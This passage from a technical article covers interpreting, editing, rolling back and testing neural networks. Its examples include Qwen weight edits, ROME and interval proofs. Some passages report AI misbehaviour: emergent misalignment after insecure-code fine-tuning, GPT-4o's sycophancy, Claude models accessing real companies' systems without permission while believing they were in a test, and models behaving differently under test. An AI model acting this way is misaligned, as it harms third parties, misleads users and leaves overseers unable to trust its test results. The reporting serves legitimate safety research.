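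Decomposing all 72 matrices of the smaller GPT-2 model revealed a part in one hidden layer that responds to names such as NBC, ABC and Fox. This part strongly affects another, which responds to news in general. A programmer might write this kind of step as a rule, "if the text mentions NBC, treat it as news", although in the network it is a matter of degree.

### Training networks to be readable

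Another approach is to train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which left each unit with few connections to trace. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still perform a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss.

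The researchers also removed each circuit and left the rest of the network in place. Performance on the task fell sharply, which showed that the network depended on the circuit. By comparison, the six parts in the princess example could produce the right word but didn't account for how the full model chose it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in networks where most weights are zero and need no explanation. A substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks, where one weight can contribute to many circuits.

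Forcing weights to zero restricts what a network can learn and doesn't help anyone read the models already in use. The OpenAI researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between their activations. A researcher could then study a mechanism in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the ordinary one.

### Will anyone be able to read a large model?

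Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, and they regard its unreadable weights as part of the danger. According to AI Frontiers' summary of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so developers can produce an intelligent system without gaining any understanding of intelligence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described AI systems as "grown rather than crafted" and said they do things nobody asked for.

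Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large models that "nobody really knows how they work internally", and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls them grown more than built. But in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei expected in 2025 that researchers would be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, much as doctors use an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

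Amodei's optimism came mainly from studies of activations. Anthropic had identified over 30 million patterns in the activations of one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, each corresponding to a concept. It had also traced some chains of reasoning, such as how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the patterns identified were a small fraction of the total.

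A scan can be useful without explaining everything, so Amodei could be right about diagnosis even if nobody reads a large model in full. The pessimists worry that an incomplete reading could miss the mechanism that matters, as the six-part explanation of "her" missed most of the computation.

Researchers also disagree about what to work on first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team moved towards methods it can test on safety problems in current models. ARC offers its tiny networks as a challenge to those who still hope for complete explanations, since researchers who can't fully explain a few hundred parameters are unlikely to explain billions.

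In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people should try to understand the data, the goal and the learning rule instead of the finished weights. This is more practical because a training program may fit on a page while the weights it produces fill a disk. Also, if a language model's weights contain millions of unrelated names and dates, a complete description of the weights can't be much shorter than the list of those facts.

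But the data, goal and learning rule don't fully determine what a network does. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT with all three the same, yet some copies relied much more than others on the shortcut of checking for shared words. To find out which ones did, an engineer would have to examine the weights or test each network on sentences that reveal the shortcut.

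## Changing what a network does

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its website charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly £50. A programmer finds the line `if total > 50`, changes `>` to `>=` and searches for other code that uses the same function. If the search turns up the invoice page, the programmer checks that too. If the fix causes problems, the programmer can restore the saved version of the old code.

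A neural network with a similar fault has no such line. Each weight contributes to many answers, and no search will list them. Engineers have four ways to change what the network does:

| Move | When it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions or settings | The network can already do what people want | The instruction has little effect |
| Fine-tune the network | People can supply examples of the right behaviour | The change spreads too far or not far enough |
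| Edit the weights directly | The fault is narrow and someone has found a cause | The edit misses related cases or damages unrelated ones |
| Return to an earlier weight file | A recent update caused the fault | Good changes disappear along with the bad one |

Researchers have tried the first three on the same fault in one small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, so it is possible to compare them.

### Instructions and settings

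The easiest way to change what a language model does is to change its instructions. The company that runs the model usually puts a text called a system prompt in front of every conversation. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes, anyone on the team can read it, and deleting it restores the old behaviour. But the prompt is an input and leaves the weights unchanged, so it helps only if the existing weights already turn it into the right behaviour.

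Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In this mode it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches the length limit. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) tried several remedies that leave the weights alone. They tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Remedy | Correct answers |
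|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| A prompt asking the model to stop repeating itself | 7.9% |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 17.6% |
| A penalty on tokens the model has already used | 22.8% |
| A forced end to thinking after 8,192 tokens | 33.4% |
| Thinking mode switched off | 48.6% |

Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, and Qwen's documentation recommends 1.0. Asking the model to stop repeating itself had almost no effect, while turning off thinking mode raised the score more than sixfold. Every row used the same weights, so the model could already solve many of these problems.

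### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs the training loop again on new examples, starting from the trained weights. It is useful when people can show the behaviour they want but don't know which weights would produce it.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B to finish its reasoning. The training examples were the model's own correct answers to practice problems, written with thinking mode off and then rearranged into the thinking format. Syed calculated the slope of the loss for each weight and trained only the weights with the steepest slopes. Training 140 weights, out of the model's 873 million, raised its MATH-500 score from 15.4 to 39.0 per cent, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A version that trained 1,398 weights reached a similar score with 50 examples and two minutes of training.

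Most of the 140 weights multiply four activations that hardly vary. One of these activations averages −2.69 and typically differs from that by only 0.07. Raising a weight on it by 0.01 therefore subtracts about 0.027 from the receiving total at every position in every text, as a bias would. Qwen's layers have no biases, so gradient descent in effect created some by changing these weights. Syed confirmed this for a version of the edit confined to those four activations by showing that adding three fixed lists of numbers to the original model's activations gave about the same accuracy.

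The fix also worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Syed hadn't used in training, where a larger version with 139,750 weights raised the score from 13.6 to 56.1 per cent. On programming problems, the model with this larger version finished its reasoning less often than the original model did. Its score fell from 27.4 to 23.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

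Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also produced harmful advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's.

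The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. This suggests that the model had learned more from the original examples than a way of writing code. Those examples fit an assistant that writes bad code when asked for code, but also one that harms its users in general. Ordinary training is underspecified in the same way, but here the engineer starts with a network that works well and may test only the behaviour the examples were meant to change.

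Good behaviour doesn't always spread as easily. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It brought misbehaviour on the test close to zero, even though the model itself faced the dilemma in the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

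In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's result shows that training on well-chosen examples can affect behavior in a different situation, but nobody has a rule for choosing them. An engineer can't tell from the examples in a fine-tuning set whether the change will spread as widely as it did in Betley's model or stay within the cases trained on.

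### Rewriting one fact

A direct edit tries to avoid this uncertainty by changing chosen weights by a calculated amount. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The method can make a language model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of a hidden layer, W, as a lookup table. The key, k, is the list of hidden activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The value, Wk, is what the layer adds at that position. The edit has three steps:

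1. Run the model on several texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations to get the key, k\*.
2. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to find a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".
3. Change W so that k\* now produces v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

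The first bracket is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the layer currently gives. The rest determines which keys the change applies to. C is a table showing which activations tend to occur together, estimated from a large sample of text. The added matrix has rank one, like each part in a parameter decomposition.

A layer with two inputs shows what C does. Let W turn the key (1, 0) into (2, 0), and suppose the engineer wants (0, 3) instead. Without C, the edit is

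```
W = |2  0|     W' = |2  0| + |-2  0| = |0  0|
    |0  1|          |0  1|   | 3  0|   |3  1|
```

The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it has nothing in common with (1, 0). But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with (1, 0), and its output moves from (1.2, 0.8) to (0, 2.6). If (0.6, 0.8) is very common in ordinary text, C⁻¹ tilts the edit away from it:

```
W' = |2  0| + |-2   1.5 | = |0   1.5 |
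     |0  1|   | 3  -2.25|   |3  -1.25|
```

Now (0.6, 0.8) keeps its old output and (1, 0) still gives (0, 3), but the output for the rarer key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (1.5, −1.25). A layer with thousands of inputs can avoid such conflicts more easily, but the formula can preserve outputs only for keys like those in the sample of text.

A rewritten fact also isn't connected to related facts the way it would be in a database. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models with questions that depend indirectly on the new fact. For instance, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. The edited models usually recalled the new fact but did very badly on these questions.

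### Locating a fault and fixing it

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to decide where to edit. They added noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so that the model lost the right answer, then restored activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers had the largest effect, so ROME makes its edits there.

In code, finding the line that causes a fault normally also shows where to fix it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether this holds for networks. They edited many facts at different layers and compared the results with causal tracing for the same facts. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

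This makes sense if a network's output is a sum of contributions from many layers. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one adds, even if the later layer had no part in producing it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

Parameter decomposition gives an engineer a more meaningful place to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part involved in predicting emoticons in the language model they had decomposed. They kept the input pattern it responds to and rewrote only the pattern it adds to the output, which changed the emoticons the model predicted. This is like changing the body of an `if` statement without changing its condition. They call the edit a proof of concept and think better edits could avoid side effects by taking the other parts into account. They also suggest fine-tuning an adapter that can change only chosen parts, so that gradient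 descent would find the new values but the changes would stay in parts an engineer can interpret.

### Thousands of edits

Small side effects matter more when edits accumulate. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output by 0.01. After 10,000 edits, that output will have moved by about 1 if the shifts were in random directions, or by 100 if they were all in the same direction.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that existing methods failed badly after about 1,000 edits in a row. It also found much lower success rates for single edits than earlier work had reported, partly because earlier tests kept supplying the correct beginning of the answer as the model wrote it.

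Kim avoided the problem by leaving the language model's weights alone and storing new facts in a separate layer on top. After 10,000 sequential edits, the model correctly answered 99.9 per cent of questions about the new facts and 97.4 per cent of reworded versions. Its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same 98.2 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning the model or an adapter on the same facts preserved at most 36.3 per cent of them and ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Kim's layer works more like a database than an edited network, and is probably the better place for facts that change often.

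### Astra's repair of Qwen

In the most widely discussed example of direct editing, Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra could run Python on the weights and had 50 forward passes, each covering a batch of practice problems or texts. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no remedy.

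Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one example of normal reasoning and one of reasoning stuck in a loop. It ran the texts through Qwen and averaged the activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction u that describes how the activations shift when the model loops.

Next, Astra looked at the weights through which hidden units add to this shift. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the edit as a formula. If w is the list of weights leading out of one hidden unit, the new list is

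w − α·(u·w)·u

The product u·w measures how far the unit pushes the activations towards looping. With u = (1, 0) and w = (0.3, 0.4), the push is 0.3. Setting α to 1 removes the push and leaves (0, 0.4). Setting α to 6 gives (−1.5, 0.4), so whenever the unit is active, it pushes away from looping five times as strongly as it used to push towards it.

Astra tried different versions of the edit on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9 per cent. Applying the edit to every unit in layers 15 and 19 raised this to 33 per cent with α = 1 and 48 per cent with α = 3. Using a random direction instead gave 12.5 per cent. The final version used α = 6 on 64 units in each of the two layers and reached 55 per cent. Each unit has 1,024 outgoing weights, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

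Maier and Barry list the results on problems that Astra hadn't seen:

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33% |

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra a model that rarely loops, Gemma 3 270M. The model's score rose from 6.8 per cent to at most 7.7 per cent. They concluded that editing could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had, but couldn't add an ability it lacked.

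### Did the edit add any skill?

Yang and colleagues tested that conclusion. In their own run, the edited model scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, up from 7.6 per cent before the edit, a gain of 44.1 points. Switching off thinking mode in the original model raised the score by 41.0 points, 93 per cent as much, without changing any weights.

A similar score could still come from solving different problems, so they also looked at the 426 problems on which the original model looped in all four attempts. They gave the original model another 32 attempts at each, using eight remedies that did not change its weights. On these problems, 97.7 per cent of the edited model's correct answers were to ones that the original model also solved at least once.

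The edit made single answers more reliable. Among finished answers, the edited model scored 3.1 points higher on MATH-500 and 9.3 points higher on GSM8K than the original model with the best other remedy. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, switching off thinking recovered only 56 per cent of the edit's gain. The edit was more useful than a change of settings on some tests, even though it added little or no mathematical skill.

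Critics also questioned how much of the result depended on Astra's understanding of the weights. Goedecke argued that a competent researcher would have used the same method, comparing looping and normal texts and then trimming the weights responsible. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026), Matthew Honnibal pointed out that Astra read raw weights without tools only in experiments with much smaller networks. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model, as human engineers do.

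Wang and colleagues at UC San Diego classify the edit as activation steering, a known technique in which researchers push a network's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Astra built the push into the weights, so its strength depends on how active the edited units are. Wang and colleagues do credit Astra for using short invented texts, which gave a much better direction than Qwen's real output.

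Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of linear limits. At each token, the edit adds (v·h)·u to the activations, where h lists the activity of the hidden units and v has one adjustable number per unit. Barry required v·h to be clearly negative at looping tokens and close to zero at productive ones, with a penalty for any token that broke the limit. The program also minimised the total size of v, which favours edits to few units. For example, if two units had activities of 2 and 1 at looping tokens but 0 and 1 at productive ones, the program would change only the first.

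Astra spent about eight hours choosing units and strengths. The linear program took a couple of runs of about a minute each and changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's edit. In Barry's tests, the smaller edit scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 50.9. The smaller edit still relied on Astra's direction and choice of layers. The score was 47.8 with a direction that Barry calculated from Qwen's own output using a simple repetition detector.

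Syed's comparison with gradient descent is less one-sided. With a 32,768-token limit, the model finished and answered correctly 52.1 per cent of the time with Astra's edit, and about 46 per cent with Syed's fine-tuned versions. With a 4,096-token limit, Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent and Syed's smaller version 39.5 per cent, because Astra's makes the model produce long reasoning and Syed's makes it stop early. Adding Syed's larger edit to Astra's at half strength raised the score at the longer limit to 62.2 per cent, higher than either edit alone.

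Syed's changes are mostly in the first three layers, and Astra's are in layers 15 and 19. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, found a third place, layer 23, where changing 1,023 weights raised the score by 29.45 points. Changes in several different places can fix the same fault, as Hase and colleagues found with facts.

### Repairing a controller and adding a command

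Another of Astra's repairs involved a network that drives a simulated car. The car has to reverse before it can jump over a strip. The trained network, which has about 172,000 weights, failed all 256 attempts. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure, but had no Python and no way to run the network. It changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5 per cent) in a single edit. The repaired network then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Maier considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

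Some edits add an ability. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that read a trained network and calculate new weights for it. One network turned written commands into sequences of actions. It had learned to combine "walk", "look" and "run" with other words, but it had seen "jump" only by itself and got every combination with "jump" wrong. Claude's program replaced the numbers that represent "jump" with the average of those for the other three verbs, and added output weights for the jumping action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the combinations from 0 to 99.8 per cent, without affecting the old commands.

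Ordinary training on commands generated from the same grammar reached 99.6 per cent but changed 152,718 weights. The small edit was enough because the network could already combine a verb with other words, and the edit only had to make it treat "jump" as one of those verbs. This fits what Takehi and colleagues concluded from Gemma, if "ability" means the underlying computation and not every behaviour it makes possible.

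Li and colleagues also tried to reuse edits on image classifiers. Copying the changed numbers into another network of the same design had almost no effect, which is expected if separately trained networks arrange their units differently. Running the program again on the other network, to measure it and calculate new numbers, preserved on average between 83 and 110 per cent of the original gain. The program is therefore worth keeping, just as programmers keep source code as well as the compiled file. Further programs, written for a classifier already edited for noisy pictures, improved it on low-contrast pictures without losing the first improvement.

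### How reliable are direct edits?

Hu and colleagues had Astra repeat the search for a better Qwen3.5-0.8B, starting from the original weights each time. All three edits changed the same matrix in layer 23:

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The number of weights an edit changes is a poor predictor of how well the edit works. An engineer who ran only the second search might have concluded that the method was useless.

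An edit that raises the score on practice problems also may not raise it on other problems. For a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the best edit raised the practice score from 54.69 to 84.38 per cent but lowered the MATH-500 score from 97.70 to 97.35 per cent. Astra rejected that edit and kept the original weights, as it did in six of the 16 searches that Hu and colleagues ran across seven kinds of task.

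Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested Astra on many small networks, with at most 50 runs per attempt and no training. Astra succeeded in 38 of 58 attempts at editing and 84 of 138 at repair. It succeeded in all 74 attempts where the weights alone determined the right answer, but in only 48 of the 122 where the grade depended on real data it couldn't see, such as new photographs. In the failures they analysed, Astra had relied on false assumptions without checking them. For example, it treated a network as linear when it wasn't, or judged the size of a repair without measuring it.

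Marasini and colleagues count side effects when scoring repairs, so a 10 per cent drop on an unrelated test lowers the score by a fifth. When the network was a language model, no model they tested came close to matching a repair found by gradient descent. They also mixed difficult edits with impossible ones, which required knowledge the network had never learned, and the three Claude models distinguished the two no better than by guessing. An engineer who asks for an impossible edit may therefore get an edit anyway, with side effects and no benefit.

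### Returning to an earlier weight file

When a fault appears after an update, the simplest fix is to restore the old weight file, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody has to know which weights caused the fault or why.

OpenAI released an update on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model had become excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April as a stopgap to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

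In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

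A programmer in this position could often reverse one change and keep the others, because version control records each separately. An update to a network mixes all its changes in the same weights, so restoring the old file also removes unrelated improvements and brings back any faults the update had fixed.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to remove a single trait from a model. An engineer fine-tunes two copies of the model on a small set of examples, one to flatter and the other to do the opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction for flattery, and moving the original model's weights in the opposite direction should reduce it. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the flattering copy and 0.52 in the other. The difference is 0.04, and the rise of 0.02 that both copies share, perhaps because their examples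 had the same format, cancels out. The paper reports using this method both to reduce flattery and to make a model misaligned on purpose.

Restoring an old file is possible only if somebody kept it and still controls the copies in use. OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers, so switching the file once changed the model for everyone. Moonshot AI can publish a corrected version of Kimi K3, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using the old one.

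## Checking what a network will do

A programmer who has fixed the shop's delivery charge code can check it with just three orders, of £49.99, £50 and £50.01, because the code makes only one comparison, with 50. An engineer who has trained a network, or rounded or edited its weights, doesn't know at which inputs its answer changes, and a right answer for one input guarantees little about a similar one.

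An engineer can test the network on a sample of inputs, prove a statement about every input in some range, or search the weights for signs of trouble without running the network. The results of any of these methods apply only if people will use the same network in the same way, and having the same weight file doesn't ensure that.

### What else affects the output

Several other parts of the system help determine what comes out:

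| Part | How a change can alter the output |
|---|---|
| Architecture code | The same weights compute a different function if the code applies a sigmoid where training used ReLU |
| Tokeniser, the scheme that splits text into tokens and numbers them | With different numbering, the network looks up the wrong rows of its word table |
| Number precision | Coarser rounding can push a sum across a unit's threshold |
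| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common |
| Instructions | The system prompt is part of the input, so it changes the activations for everything after it |

These changes can have large effects, as switching off Qwen3.5-0.8B's thinking mode did.

Even with all five parts fixed, identical requests can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model should always have picked the most likely token. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

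The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Computers usually keep more digits than this, but a forward pass through a large model involves billions of additions. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of the answer on different text.

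A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user cannot see or control. The researchers rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the system was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

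Faults in the servers can also make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour.
- A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
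- A compiler fault affected a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

A temporary fix for another problem had hidden the compiler fault. In that other problem, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped altogether. When Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the temporary fix, the compiler fault began to affect users.

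Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults also affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems people use.

A similar problem arose with settings and instructions in spring 2026, when users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse. The weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes: the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages. Several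 weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the new line. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, and one test showed that the limit caused a 3 per cent drop.

A test result therefore applies to the whole configuration that was tested. An engineer can record the code and tokeniser versions, the precision, the settings and the prompt with the weight file, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. Programmers similarly record the version of every library a program depends on.

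### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, and an engineer tests it on n inputs chosen independently at random. The chance that every test succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a network fails on a small fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n tests drawn independently at random from those inputs is about e^(−pn), which is 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would therefore produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. So when a network passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

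Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no recorded complications, provided that the report covers more than 30 patients. For a network that people will use 10 million times, it gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures possible in 10 million uses |
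|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true number of failures could be anywhere from zero to 10,000. Lowering that upper limit to 10 would take three million tests without a failure, and a person or a program would have to judge each answer.

The rule holds only for tests that played no part in improving the network. Suppose 20 of 3,000 tests fail and the engineer fine-tunes the network until all 3,000 pass. Those passes don't justify a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, because the engineer has fitted the network to those tests. Hu and colleagues' edit of Qwen3.5-9B, for example, improved only the practice score.

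### When real use differs from the tests

The tests must also come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Suppose a network always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100 real requests but only 1 in 100,000 of the inputs an engineer samples from. A set of 3,000 tests then has a 97 per cent chance of including no such request and finding nothing wrong. In 10 million uses, the network will fail 100,000 times, ten times the supposed limit. Underspecified training makes failures that tests miss more likely, as McCoy and colleagues found with their copies of BERT.

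If a model can detect tests and behaves differently during them, its test results are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Running more tests doesn't help, because they all have whatever feature the model uses to detect them.

Both problems arose in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organisation's system. According to Anthropic's first report, on 30 July, the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between the company and the partner that built the tests.

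Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic restarted the model from several points in the record and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

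Claude Opus 4.7 did recognise that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran part of this incident, the model kept accessing the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67 per cent, but adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent. A single line in the input can therefore change a failure rate threefold, and testers can't try every such line.

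Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. None of its cybersecurity exercises had given a model both mixed signs about whether the setting was real and a task with no permitted solution. The incidents were also extremely rare, occurring in only seven runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. A random sample of a few thousand records would almost certainly have missed all seven.

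Random variation in test scores can also hide a real difference between two versions of a model. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks that earned a reward only if the model accepted failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

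Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that its surroundings were at least partly fake. This time the belief was correct, so the results don't show what the newer models would do in a situation they believed was real. The results also don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur outside tests.

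In the Mythos 5 incident, the model treated the real world as a test and behaved badly, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic suggests that the model's behaviour could be a side effect of training, since many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to behave well only when tested, but a model that has met many of them also has more reason to suspect that a real situation is a test.

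### Proving that no input fails

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The XOR network from the beginning is small enough to show how. Without the ReLU on its output, it computes

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Suppose each input can be any number between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to know the range of y. The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers:

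1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too.
2. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible y is therefore 0 − 2·1 = −2, and the highest is 2 − 2·0 = 2.

The output can never leave this range, but the range is much too wide because interval bounds treat h1 and h2 as if they could vary separately. The output would reach −2 only if h1 were 0 and h2 were 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same sum.

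The engineer can get the exact range by splitting the problem according to whether h2 is active. Call the sum of the inputs s.

- If s is at most 1, h2 is 0 and y = s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If s is at least 1, h2 is s − 1 and y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1. Once the engineer fixes which ReLU units are active, the formula is linear and ordinary algebra gives exact limits.

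The same two cases show how the network handles noisy inputs. If one input is between 0.9 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.1, s lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Both formulas then give an output between 0.9 and 1, so noise of this size can't turn a "yes" into a "no". Testing the four rows of the XOR table, or even a million points in between, wouldn't prove this for every input in these ranges.

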